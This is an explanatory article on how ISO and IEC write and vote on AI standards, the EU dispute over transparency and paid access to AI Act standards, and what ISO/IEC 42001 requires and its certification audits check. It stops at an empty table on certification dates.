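# ISO and IEC standards for AI fairness, safety and transparency

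## What are ISO and IEC, and what is a standard?

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are two non-governmental bodies in Geneva that publish technical standards, which are written specifications, agreed between countries, for products, services and ways of running an organisation. An ISO standard sets the dimensions of shipping containers, and an IEC standard defines the waterproof ratings on phones. SC 42, a subcommittee that the two bodies share, has written standards for artificial intelligence (AI) since 2018, including some on bias, safety and transparency. Companies show customers certificates based on one of these documents, and the European committee that writes standards for the EU's AI Act works with SC 42 on others. The value of these uses depends on what the documents contain. Some standards set a test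 with a pass mark, others tell a company how to organise its work, and many only explain a subject.

### Two associations with no power to compel

ISO came into existence in February 1947, following a conference of 25 national standards bodies in London the previous October. IEC dates from 1906 and covers electrical and electronic technology; ISO covers nearly everything else. Both are private associations under Swiss law whose members are national organisations. In ISO, for example, the British Standards Institution (BSI) represents the United Kingdom and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) represents the United States. ISO's 2026 statutes admit one body per country and give each full member one vote; correspondent and subscriber members have none. Although ISO is a private association, many of its members belong to their country's government or hold a mandate from it, while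 others are private organisations, according to Environmental Expert's *International Organization for Standardization (ISO)*.

Under ISO's statutes, International Standards are recommendations, "each member remaining free either to follow or not to follow them". ISO also has no power over companies. It employs no inspectors and levies no fines. A standard becomes binding on a company when someone else makes it mandatory, such as a customer who writes it into a contract or a legislature that refers to it in a law.

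ISO's main source of funds is selling standards, so most of them cost money to read. SC 42 has backed at least one exception. At its April 2023 meeting in Berlin, it supported a request to make ISO/IEC 22989, its standard on AI terminology, freely available.

Neither body's field fully covers computing, so in 1987 they set up a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1. Each of its subcommittees covers one subject, such as software engineering (SC 7) or information security (SC 27). The committee's *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2025) reports that 47 national bodies and more than 4,500 experts take part in the work, and its *Strategic Business Plan* (2025) reports over 3,600 published standards.

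At its 2017 plenary in Vladivostok, JTC 1 decided to add a subcommittee for AI, SC 42, and appointed Wael William Diab, an American, as chair (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). The boards that supervise technical work at ISO and IEC had to approve the decision, and ISO's board had comments. SC 42 answered them at its first meeting, in Beijing on 18–20 April 2018, where it passed a resolution to include societal concerns in its programme of work. The boards gave their final approval in May 2018, according to the *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2025). That month SC 42 also took over JTC 1's work on big data, and its catalogue still includes five documents on big data vocabulary and architecture.

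Diab remains chair until the end of 2027, and ANSI runs the secretariat. The committee's scope, as ISO publishes it, has two parts: to lead JTC 1's own programme of AI standards, and to guide the other ISO and IEC committees that develop AI applications. That second task explains why SC 42 now has more joint working groups than working groups of its own. (A further joint group, on governance, finished its work and disbanded in April 2022.)

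| Group | Subject | Shared with |
|---|---|---|
| WG 1 | Foundational standards | – |
| WG 2 | Data | – |
| WG 3 | Trustworthiness | – |
| WG 4 | Use cases and applications | – |
| WG 5 | Computational approaches and characteristics | – |
| JWG 2 | Testing of AI-based systems | SC 7, software engineering |
| JWG 3 | AI in health informatics | ISO/TC 215, health informatics |
| JWG 4 | Functional safety and AI | IEC/SC 65A, system aspects |
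| JWG 5 | Natural language processing | ISO/TC 37, language and terminology |
| JWG 6 | Conformity assessment schemes | ISO/CASCO, conformity assessment |
| JWG 7 | AI in financial systems | ISO/TC 68, financial services |

The committee has grown fast. In December 2020, ISO listed 6 published documents under SC 42, with 31 participating members and 16 observing members. By September 2025, the committee had 49 participating members, which must vote on drafts, and 26 observing members, which may comment. ISO's June 2026 catalogue listed 43 published documents and 49 in preparation, several of which are new editions of existing documents or amendments to them. The whole committee meets twice a year. The hosts of its April 2026 meeting expected more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*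 (2026).

### Document types, and the word "shall"

ISO and IEC publish several types of document, though people outside the committees tend to call them all "standards". Three of these types matter here.

An **International Standard** has to pass the strictest approval. It carries no prefix, only a number and a year: ISO/IEC 42001:2023.

A **Technical Specification** (TS) covers a subject that is still developing, or on which members cannot yet agree enough for an International Standard. It may contain requirements.

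A **Technical Report** (TR) informs. It might survey methods or collect use cases, and it contains no requirements.

A subject can move up through these types as agreement on it grows. SC 42 published a Technical Report on AI in safety functions, TR 5469, in 2024. A joint group is now drafting a Technical Specification on the same subject, TS 22440, whose first part is titled "Requirements". SC 42 mentions a possible later move to an International Standard.

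The more important distinction is between requirements and guidance within a document. ISO and IEC drafting rules give a few ordinary verbs fixed meanings. "Shall" marks a requirement, which anyone who claims to conform to the document must meet. "Should" marks a recommendation, "may" a permission, and "can" a possibility. Suppose a standard said "the organisation shall keep a record of test results". An auditor could ask to see the record, and an organisation without one would not conform. If the standard said "the organisation should consider keeping a record", an organisation that considered it and decided against it would have followed the recommendation.

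A document's type does not determine whether it sets requirements or gives guidance. ISO/IEC 23894, on risk management, and ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing the impact of AI systems, are both full International Standards, but they give guidance, so a company cannot fail them as it could fail a requirement.

A product standard sets requirements for a product, while a management system standard sets requirements for an organisation, which must have a policy, assign duties, manage its risks and review its own performance. ISO/IEC 42001, the best known of SC 42's documents, is a management system standard. Meeting every "shall" in such a standard does not establish how well any particular product performs.

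### Who checks

Conformity assessment means checking whether a product, system or organisation meets a standard's requirements. The maker can do the checking and declare the result, or a customer or an independent body can do it.

Certification is a written statement by an outside auditor that the requirements are met. The audits and certificates come from certification bodies, many of them commercial firms, that are separate from ISO, which does not certify anyone itself.

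Accreditation is official confirmation, usually from a national accreditation body, that a certification body is competent. SC 42 wrote ISO/IEC 42006:2025, which adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for bodies that audit and certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditation bodies can use it when they assess those certification bodies.

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission requests to support an EU law and the European standards organisations write. An ISO or IEC standard does not automatically count as one. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, companies that follow it get a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities assume they meet the legal duties it covers. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards for the AI Act and may adopt ISO/IEC texts or write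 its own. This work has drawn scrutiny because it is close to law-making. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman pressed the Commission for more openness about how the standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### What a usable benchmark needs

A hospital or regulator can use a standard to decide whether a system is good enough only if the standard names a characteristic, defines a measure and a procedure for taking it, and sets a threshold.

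ISO 8317, for example, sets requirements for reclosable child-resistant packages, such as medicine bottles. The characteristic is child resistance, and the measure is the share of young children who fail to open the package in a specified test. Testers give a panel of up to 200 children aged 42 to 51 months five minutes with the package. Those who have not opened it then watch an adult do so and get five more minutes. The threshold has two parts. At least 85% of the children must fail in the first five minutes, and at least 80% must still have failed after the full ten. A second test checks that adults can use the package. At least 90% of a panel of adults aged 50 to 70 must open it and close it properly.

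A standard needs all of these elements to work as a test. Without a threshold, a laboratory could report that 74% of the children failed to open the bottle, but a pharmacist would not know whether to stock it. Without a fixed procedure, a manufacturer could make the test easier to pass by recruiting two-year-olds. The measure also has to track the characteristic. The force needed to turn a cap is much easier to measure than the behaviour of 200 children, but it is a poor substitute because a four-year-old may manage a stiff cap and still fail to open a low-force cap with a clever catch.

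The 80% figure is a committee's judgement rather than an experimental result. It allows one child in five to get into the bottle, and the committee had to decide that this was tolerable, given what medicine packaging can achieve and what older patients can manage. Every threshold involves a judgement of this kind. Setting one is comparatively easy for child-resistant caps, because the product does a single job and everybody agrees what counts as failure.

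Standards writers and machine-learning researchers use the word "benchmark" for different things. ISO/IEC's *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics* (2026), Technical Report TR 42106, defines a benchmark as a "reference point against which comparisons can be made". The definition comes from an older standard on the performance of IT projects. Benchmarking an AI system means comparing its quality characteristics, which are named properties such as robustness or transparency, either against that reference point or with those of other systems.

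In machine learning, a benchmark is usually the test itself, a shared set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is the classic example. Researchers ran their image classifiers on the same pictures, counted the wrong labels and ranked the results. When a developer reports that a model scores 90% on a benchmark, "benchmark" means the set of questions. In the ISO/IEC sense, it would mean the value the 90% is compared with.

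A machine-learning benchmark normally supplies a measure and a procedure but no reference value, so it can show which of two models did better but not whether either is fit to read X-rays. Conversely, a requirement of "95% accuracy" means little until somebody specifies the test data. Standards work and machine-learning benchmarking are connected. The bibliography of TR 42106 includes ImageNet, and MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs machine-learning benchmarks, has liaison status with SC 42, which lets it contribute but not vote.

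### The main AI documents

The table lists the most important documents for fairness, safety and transparency, along with the general ones on management, risk, quality and testing. Two of the entries, ISO/IEC 24029 and ISO/IEC 42119, are series. As of June 2026, ISO/IEC 24029 had two published parts, of different types, and a third in draft. Only part 2 of ISO/IEC 42119 had been published.

| Document | Type | Year | Subject |
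|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | International Standard | 2023 | AI management system |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | International Standard | 2023 | Risk management |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | International Standard | 2025 | AI system impact assessment |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | International Standard | 2023 | Quality model for AI systems |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Technical Report | 2021 | Bias in AI systems and AI-aided decision making |
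| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Technical Specification | 2024 | Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical Report | 2024 | Functional safety and AI systems |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Part 1: Technical Report; part 2: International Standard | 2021; 2023 | Robustness of neural networks |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | International Standard | 2025 | Transparency taxonomy of AI systems |
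| ISO/IEC 42119 | Part 2: Technical Specification | 2025 | Testing of AI |

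## How is an AI standard written, and who decides what it says?

Experts in a working group write the text of an SC 42 standard, and national standards bodies vote on it. Both steps follow the rules in the ISO/IEC Directives, which cover procedure in Part 1 and drafting in Part 2.

### From proposal to publication

A subject often enters the programme as a preliminary work item, which commits nobody to a finished document. At its April 2024 meeting in Seoul, SC 42 registered one on "trustworthiness fact labels" for AI systems and backed a Korean editor for it, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). The labels were still a preliminary item a year and a half later, when the November edition of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) listed them. (ETUC is the European Trade Union Confederation.)

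To go further, a subject needs a formal proposal with a scope and a nominated editor. Participating members have twelve weeks to vote on it, or eight if the committee prefers. In Seoul, SC 42 asked for an eight-week ballot on a standard for measuring how well AI systems perform classification and similar tasks. Two-thirds of those voting must approve the proposal, and in a committee as large as SC 42, at least five members must also each name an expert to do the work.

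The experts then write working drafts. National bodies nominate them, but they take part in a personal capacity and do not cast their country's vote. When the group has a draft it is ready to defend, the national bodies receive it as a committee draft and agree on their comments in national committees. For example, a trustworthiness group at DIN, Germany's national standards body, follows the SC 42 working group of the same name. The working group responds to the comments and may need to write a second committee draft.

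An International Standard must also pass the enquiry stage. All national members of ISO and IEC, including those that do not sit on SC 42, get twelve weeks to vote on a Draft International Standard and can collect comments from the public. The vote on ISO/IEC 42105, which gives guidance on human oversight of AI, ran from 24 November 2025 to 16 February 2026. If the comments lead to technical changes, an eight-week vote on a final draft follows. Otherwise, the committee can go straight to publication.

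| Step | Who votes | What approval takes |
|---|---|---|
| New proposal | Participating members of SC 42 | Two-thirds of those voting, and five members that each name an expert |
| Committee draft | Participating members of SC 42 | Consensus; in case of doubt, two-thirds of those voting may be enough |
| Draft and final draft of an International Standard | All national members | Two-thirds of the participating members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
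| Technical Specification | Participating members of SC 42 | Two-thirds of those voting |
| Technical Report | Participating members of SC 42 | A simple majority of those voting |

The two voting conditions for an International Standard give a minority some power to block it. Suppose 40 participating members and 10 other countries vote on a draft. At least 27 of the 40 must be in favour, and no more than 12 of all 50 may be against. A draft with 27 participating members in favour and 13 against would fail even if the other 10 countries all supported it. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons do not count.

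Technical Specifications and Technical Reports skip the enquiry among all national members. A Technical Report can also skip the proposal ballot. In Seoul, for example, SC 42 passed a resolution to start one on use cases of human-machine teaming. Technical Reports are therefore the easiest type of document to publish, but they are also the only type that cannot contain requirements.

### What counts as consensus

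ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement with an "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part" of the interests concerned. The process must also try to take every party's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. Consensus does not require unanimity. The committee's leadership judges whether it has been reached, and has wide discretion because the definition does not specify how long opposition must last to be "sustained" or whose interests are "important".

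Members of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 usually agree. The committee recorded an objection to only one of the 34 numbered resolutions from the Seoul meeting. The United States opposed a second ballot on a proposed specification for "lightweight" AI systems, but the committee went ahead with the ballot. Members also agreed to resist a proposal from SC 7, the software engineering subcommittee, for a new standard on testing machine-learning systems. SC 42 thought the standard would overlap with a specification the two committees were already developing together, and asked that any extra material go into that specification.

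The need for broad agreement probably favors general advice over specific limits in a standard. A delegation might oppose a 5% error limit because it thinks the limit is too strict, or too lax for its hospitals. Few delegations would hold out against advice to choose an error limit suited to the system's purpose, but that advice leaves the reader to decide what the limit should be.

### Requirements that somebody can check

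The drafting rules allow a requirement only if somebody can verify it objectively. They rule out phrases such as "sufficiently strong", because two inspectors could disagree about what is sufficient. They also bar requirements on a product's reliability or lifetime when no known test could confirm them reasonably quickly.

A sentence such as "the system shall be sufficiently fair" would break this rule. A working group could fix it by naming a measure, a test procedure and a limit, as the standard for child-resistant packaging does. Or it could write "the organisation shall document how it assessed the fairness of the system", which an auditor can verify by asking for the document. Both versions satisfy the rule, but only the first concerns how the system behaves. The second is much easier to agree on, for the reasons above. The rule therefore protects companies from arbitrary auditors, but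 it does not require SC 42 to write tests of AI systems.

The European Commission uses a stricter checklist for the harmonised standards that support EU laws. It told the European Ombudsman that tests must be reproducible and must show compliance "in an objectively verifiable manner". Requirements should also concern a product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. In February 2025, about a dozen officials applied the checklist to all the draft standards for the AI Act. One of the main problems they found was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

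### One document's three years

TR 42106, the Technical Report on benchmarking AI systems, took 38 months even though it had the lightest approval route. The project began on 5 May 2023, according to the ISO/IEC project entry that DIN keeps. Working Group 3, on trustworthiness, drafted the report. The text reached the committee-draft stage in 2024, and ISO/IEC (2026) published the report at least 18 months later, on 20 July 2026.

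The finished report has 21 pages. It did not need a proposal ballot or an enquiry among all national members, and it needed only a simple majority in the final vote, so most of the time must have gone into drafting, comments, editing and waiting for the next step.

Other projects have also run late. When SC 42 started its report on human-machine teaming in April 2024, it planned to have a committee draft that August and to publish a year after starting. The ballot on the committee draft was not due to close until 26 February 2026, according to ETUC's December 2025 newsletter. SC 42 also planned to publish ISO/IEC 23282, on evaluating natural language processing systems, in October 2025, but national bodies were still commenting on a committee draft that December.

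Committees may now use AI for some of this work. ANSI's *ISO and IEC Publish Updated Guidance on the Use of AI* (2026) reports that ISO and IEC released version 2.0 of their guidance in June 2026. The guidance lists acceptable uses for three categories of tools: those an individual expert uses, those a national body licenses and those ISO or IEC licenses. It also covers confidentiality, intellectual property and data protection. Confidentiality matters because an expert who pastes an unreleased draft into a public chatbot may be disclosing it.

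### Who takes part in SC 42

Nobody appears to have published a count of SC 42's experts by employer. The committee does give a country for the people it appoints, and its Seoul resolutions name enough of them for a rough count by country. In those resolutions, SC 42 thanked eleven convenors, who run its working groups and other groups. Two came from Japan and one each from Canada, China, Denmark, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States. All of these countries except China were in the high-income group.

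The project editors were more varied. SC 42 nominated or appointed twelve for new projects at the same meeting. India and Korea had two each, and China, France, Germany, Japan, Uganda, the United Kingdom and the United States had one each. The twelfth came from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Editors keep the draft between meetings, so a country with an editor has some influence beyond its single vote. But this list covers only one meeting, and a nomination does not show who wrote most of the text.

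Participation is lower in SC 42's parent committee. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) listed 25 participating members for its plenary in São Paulo in May 2026. Nigeria and South Africa were the only African countries among them, and Brazil, the host, was the only Latin American one. Peru attended as an observer.

China's own figures are larger. In November 2026, an official of the State Administration for Market Regulation told a press conference that China had led the development of 78 international standards on AI, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Of these, 29 are foundational standards on subjects such as data governance and trustworthiness. The other 49 apply to particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing, and involved 15 technical standards bodies.

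The 78 standards include work from committees other than SC 42, whose whole published catalogue is far smaller, so the total doesn't measure China's share of SC 42's work. "Led" might mean that a Chinese expert edited the text, or only that China made the proposal. The figures do show that the Chinese government treats international AI standards as a national effort, with a ministry-level agency coordinating companies and research institutes.

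### Who takes part in JTC 21

JTC 21, the European committee that writes standards for the AI Act, has its own members and attracts much more scrutiny. Its November 2025 plenary in Copenhagen drew about 200 registered participants from 22 European countries, according to ETUC.

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that researches corporate lobbying, sorted 143 members of JTC 21 by affiliation. It classed 55% as working for companies or consultancies and 9% as belonging to civil society.

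But JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness surveyed participants in March 2025, and according to the European Commission, the answers showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

The two results may differ mainly in how they treat consultants. A self-employed consultant could count as an "independent" in the survey and as part of a consultancy in the other count. The survey also relied on people describing themselves, and a nominally independent consultant may have a technology company as a client. Outsiders cannot resolve the difference because the survey results are on a platform that requires a login, and the membership list there shows only which national body appointed each expert. Neither figure is evidence about SC 42.

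### The complaint about industry, and the reply

Critics argue that large companies have too much influence over AI standards, and that everyone else lacks the time and money to match them. An engineer whose employer pays for three years of meetings can attend all of them, while a charity, a small firm or a standards body in a poor country has to find the money for salaries and air fares. When SC 42 held its October 2025 plenary in Sydney, none of the contributors to ETUC's newsletter, which exists to widen participation, could attend in person, so they had to report on the meeting from its documents.

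Attempts to speed up the work can make this worse. In October 2025, the board that oversees CEN and CENELEC's technical work asked JTC 21 to set up small drafting groups of "already active experts" for six of its most delayed standards. It also allowed publication without a final vote if the enquiry vote was positive. Some JTC 21 experts objected, and the chair drew up a plan to address their concerns.

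BEUC, the European consumer organisation, wants to limit what legislators hand over to standards bodies. Its *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) calls for a check on every new product law of this type to make sure it does not delegate law-making. BEUC also wants the Commission to be able to insist that only European bodies draft a given standard, which would keep the drafting out of ISO and IEC.

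Defenders of the system point to its voting rules. The United States has most of the largest AI companies but only one vote, the same as Luxembourg. Companies have no vote, which prevents them from buying an outcome directly. The voting rules have less effect on drafting, where experts work without votes. A multinational can also have employees on several countries' national committees at once.

Outsiders can also take part through public comment. In the European process, anyone from a member country can comment on a draft during the enquiry, even without belonging to the national standards body. But by then the working group has usually been working on the text for years. A commenter has a few weeks to read it and may not know why the group rejected an alternative.

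Consumer groups, trade unions and other organisations can also take part without a vote. In SC 42 they do this as liaisons, but industry bodies can be liaisons too. In Seoul, SC 42 approved two liaisons in the top category, MedTech Europe, which is a trade association for medical technology companies, and the World Economic Forum.

EU law gives four organisations a recognised role in JTC 21, and the EU helps pay for it. The yearly averages below come from the European Commission and cover each group's work on all standards, not only those on AI.

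| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grant per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million | Runs the working group that drafts the risk and quality management standards |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work from a distance |
| ETUC | Trade unions | €366,000 | Leads the inclusiveness task group |

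These positions carry real influence, particularly the one held by SBS. But the Commission concedes that the four still struggle to contribute to international standards because of slow procedures, the cost of taking part and a lack of skills. It also defends a central role for industry, because companies have the technical knowledge that the standards need and will have to apply them.

SC 42 has tried to bring in more countries. An ISO training programme brought delegates from Asia-Pacific economies to the Seoul plenary. In December 2025, ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (the UN agency for telecommunications) held a summit on AI standards, also in Seoul, and issued a joint statement with commitments on human rights. The statement did not change the voting rules in the Directives, so its effect will depend on whether working groups recruit people who know about human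 rights.

### The Ombudsman's case

In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory also asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of one working group. The Commission replied that it did not hold them. Several of its officials can log in to JTC 21's folders, but the Commission says the documents belong to CEN and CENELEC and stay on their platform. JTC 21's code of conduct also restricts participants from revealing who else took part or whom they work for.

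In July 2025, the group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The Ombudsman cannot investigate CEN and CENELEC, which are private associations, so the complaint concerned the Commission's supervision of them. The group wanted the Commission to ensure that the committee had a more balanced membership and that the public could see its minutes and working documents, the affiliations of all its experts and the clients of its consultants. It modelled these requests on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups.

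Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, opened an inquiry that September. In a letter, she put questions to the Commission and asked to inspect its documents (Anjinho, 2025). The Commission replied the following February with two main arguments. It said that a harmonised standard has no legal effect until the EU's Official Journal cites it, so drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, and that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also said that the rules for expert groups require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would shut out the companies that make AI systems if the rules applied to JTC 21.

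The second argument is a strong reason not to copy the rules wholesale, but it is no reason to stop an expert from an AI company taking part under the company's name. The first argument rests on the date when a standard takes legal effect, but the experts have made their choices by then, and minutes would be the main evidence of how they made them. In April 2026, Anjinho wrote to the Commission that the EU's Court of Justice had not decided whether the public has a right to such documents, according to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026).

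The inquiry closed on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) finds that the Commission has taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and meaningfully reviews the standards before it approves them. Anjinho also noted the Commission's work to involve civil society. She encouraged it to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and added a series of suggestions, which it does not have to follow. The complainant did not get the list of affiliations it had asked for.

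The rules on European standardisation may change. Adach (2026) reports in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that the Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace the one from 2012.

### Paying to read a standard

TR 42106 costs 135 Swiss francs, more than six francs a page. The price is a nuisance for a student but trivial for a large company. It becomes a legal problem when a law relies on the text, because people then have to pay to find out what they are legally expected to do.

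The Court of Justice dealt with this problem in *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (C-588/21 P). Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for four harmonised standards on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect commercial interests, as CECE's *Malamud/Right to Know CJEU Judgment* recounts. A lower EU court agreed with the Commission.

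On 5 March 2024, the Court of Justice ruled for the two organisations. It had already held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, even though private bodies write them. The case note *Is it really all about the money* explains that the Official Journal prints only a reference to each standard, while the standards bodies own the copyright and control who can read the text. The Court reasoned that people must be able to learn what the law requires of them, and it found an overriding public interest in disclosing the four standards.

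Euronews (2024) reported that CEN and CENELEC stressed that the judgment had left their copyright intact. Lawyers for the applicants, however, said the judgment would require "a full reset of the European Standardisation System".

The dispute reached ISO and IEC because some harmonised standards are ISO or IEC texts republished as European standards. On 27 September 2024, the Commission decided to grant access to some of these. ISO and IEC asked the EU's General Court that December to annul the decision. They argue that the Commission read the March judgment too broadly, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Recours introduit le 6 décembre 2024*. They also rely on a World Trade Organization agreement that gives international standards a role in reducing trade barriers. The Official Journal's English notice, *Action brought on 6 December 2024* (2025), includes their argument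 that WTO members do not expect them to do this work for free.

A second ruling followed on 21 April 2026. A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking wanted the authorities to enforce the EU's emission limits for filter cigarettes. The directive that sets these limits refers to ISO standards for measuring emissions. According to a summary by IBF Solutions, the Court held that people must have free access to international standards when an EU directive refers to them in this way. Clarke-Williams (2026) reports in *ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access* that the EU would be responsible for the costs.

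The standards bodies have so far made relatively few standards free to access. CEN and CENELEC had 24,982 European standards in early 2026, of which 3,614 were harmonised. DIN offered 446 standards free of charge on its platform, according to KAN's *The end of the “paywall” for standards?*. DIN takes "access" to mean reading a text online. Its sales arm reported no financial damage so far, partly because the European standards institutes interpret the 2024 ruling narrowly.

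Both rulings depend on a link between the standard and a law. When the Commission replied to the Ombudsman in February 2026, the Official Journal had not yet cited any harmonised standard for the AI Act. An SC 42 document that companies follow by choice, or because a customer requires it, falls outside the rulings, and ISO and IEC can keep charging for it.

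## What does ISO/IEC 42001 require, and what does a certificate show?

When a company advertises an ISO certificate for its AI, the certificate is normally for ISO/IEC 42001, which SC 42 published in December 2023. The standard applies to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, from a sole trader to a public authority. India adopted the text unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). The requirements follow the template ISO uses for all its management system standards, which share clause titles and much of their wording. A company that already meets ISO 9001, on quality, or ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, will know the structure.

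### What the organisation must do

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. The preview in iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2023) shows that clause 4 covers the organisation's context. The organisation identifies the laws, contracts and expectations that affect its AI, and its own role, such as developer, provider or customer. It then sets the boundaries of the management system.

Clause 5, on leadership, requires top management to adopt an AI policy that commits the organisation to meeting applicable requirements and to continual improvement. Top management must also make someone responsible for keeping the management system in line with the standard and for reporting on the system's performance.

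Clause 6, on planning, has the most substance. The organisation must set criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, assess its AI risks against them, and plan how to treat those risks. A designated manager must approve the plan and accept any remaining risk. The organisation must also assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and societies, including through foreseeable misuse. It must document the results, but it decides whether to show them to outsiders. It must also set objectives for its AI work and make them measurable "if practicable".

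Clause 7, on support, covers resources, competent staff, communication and document control. Clause 8, on operation, requires the organisation to carry out its plans and repeat the risk and impact assessments at planned intervals or when something significant changes. It must also control the relevant products and services it buys.

Clause 9, on evaluation, requires the organisation to decide what to measure, how and when, and to keep the results. The organisation must also audit itself, and top management must review the whole system at intervals the organisation chooses. Clause 10, on improvement, requires the organisation to correct any nonconformity (a failure to meet a requirement), deal with the consequences and consider whether it needs to remove the cause.

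All of this can be checked, but the organisation supplies most of the content. Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* (2025) lists "How do we judge acceptable error?" among the questions that the standard helps teams to answer consistently. The standard helps by providing a procedure for reaching and recording an answer, so two companies could follow it faithfully and accept very different error rates.

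### The 38 controls and the statement of applicability

ISO defines a control as anything that maintains or changes a risk, such as a policy, a process or a device. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls in nine groups.

| Group | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Set up a process for reporting concerns |
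| A.4 Resources | 5 | Document the data that the AI system uses |
| A.5 Impact assessment | 4 | Assess and document effects on individuals and groups |
| A.6 Life cycle | 9 | Define how to verify and validate the system, and the criteria for doing so |
| A.7 Data | 5 | Set data quality requirements and ensure the data meet them |
| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | Plan how to tell users about incidents |
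| A.9 Use | 3 | Ensure that people use the system as intended |
| A.10 Third parties and customers | 3 | Divide responsibilities between the organisation, suppliers and customers |

An organisation does not have to adopt all the controls in Annex A, even though they are worded with "shall". It first decides which controls it needs to address its own risks, then compares its list with Annex A to check that it has missed nothing necessary. It may also add its own controls. It then produces a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies what it included and left out. For example, a company that only buys AI might leave out several development controls on the grounds that its risk assessment gave no reason for them.

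Annex B gives guidance on each control, and the organisation has even more freedom with it because it does not have to justify ignoring the guidance. Neither fairness nor bias appears in clauses 4 to 10 or in the 38 controls, although ISO's help site lists "Promoting fairness, inclusivity, and avoidance of bias" among the core components of the standard. Annex B mentions fairness as one area that an impact assessment "can include", and suggests that records of training data note known or potential bias. A company that follows this guidance will probably look for unfair outcomes, but a company can conform without following it, as long as its impact assessment covers the consequences for people in some other way.

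### How the audit works

ISO/IEC 17021-1 gives the general rules for auditing management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006:2025 adds rules for AI. NABCB, India's accreditation board for certifiers, sets out the clauses of both standards in a checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors study the documents to understand how the company designed its management system and whether it is ready for a full audit. In stage 2, they examine whether the system works in practice, partly to confirm that the company "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures".

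Auditors interview staff, watch the work and read records. They look at only a sample, and their report must include a disclaimer saying so. They may never see the AI system's code. Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the company will withhold confidential material, such as source code or raw data. The audit can go ahead without it if the certifier concludes that it can still judge the management system adequately.

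Before granting a certificate, the certifier must verify that the company has corrected any major nonconformity. For a minor one, an acceptable plan for correcting it is enough. The people who decide whether to grant the certificate must be different from those who carried out the audit.

A certificate normally runs for three years. The auditors return for a surveillance audit in each of the first two years, and for a renewal audit in the third. Surveillance audits need not cover the whole management system, but they must look at complaints, changes and the correction of earlier problems. The certifier can audit at short notice, for example to investigate a complaint. It must suspend the certificate if the management system persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements.

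The certificate must state its scope, which is the set of activities, products and services that the management system covers. The scope can be as narrow as a single department, which can count as the "organisation", according to *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* by the AIQI Consortium, an industry group. The group adds that a new company that is not yet fully operational may be able to get a certificate if it can show that it has suitable policies and procedures in place. ISO/IEC 42006 somewhat limits how narrow the scope can be by requiring the certifier to ensure that it includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system.

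The certificate must also identify the version of the statement of applicability that the auditors used, and state that it does not authorise the company to label its products, processes or services.

### Who audits the auditors

The company under audit pays the certifier, which gives the certifier a reason to be lenient. To limit this risk, the rules bar a certifier from advising its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and from carrying out their internal audits. The certifier also may not outsource the certification audit to another firm.

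ISO/IEC 42006 also sets minimum qualifications for auditors. They need at least four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI systems, 24 hours of relevant training, and supervised experience of auditing management systems. Team leaders need experience of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, although three information security audits are accepted instead during a transition period of up to two years. These qualifications are reasonable for examining how a company runs its AI work, but one year of work related to AI systems is not much preparation for spotting a flaw in a statistical test of a model.

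Certification began well before these rules existed. *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026), by the consultancy Tesseract Academy, gives the following dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
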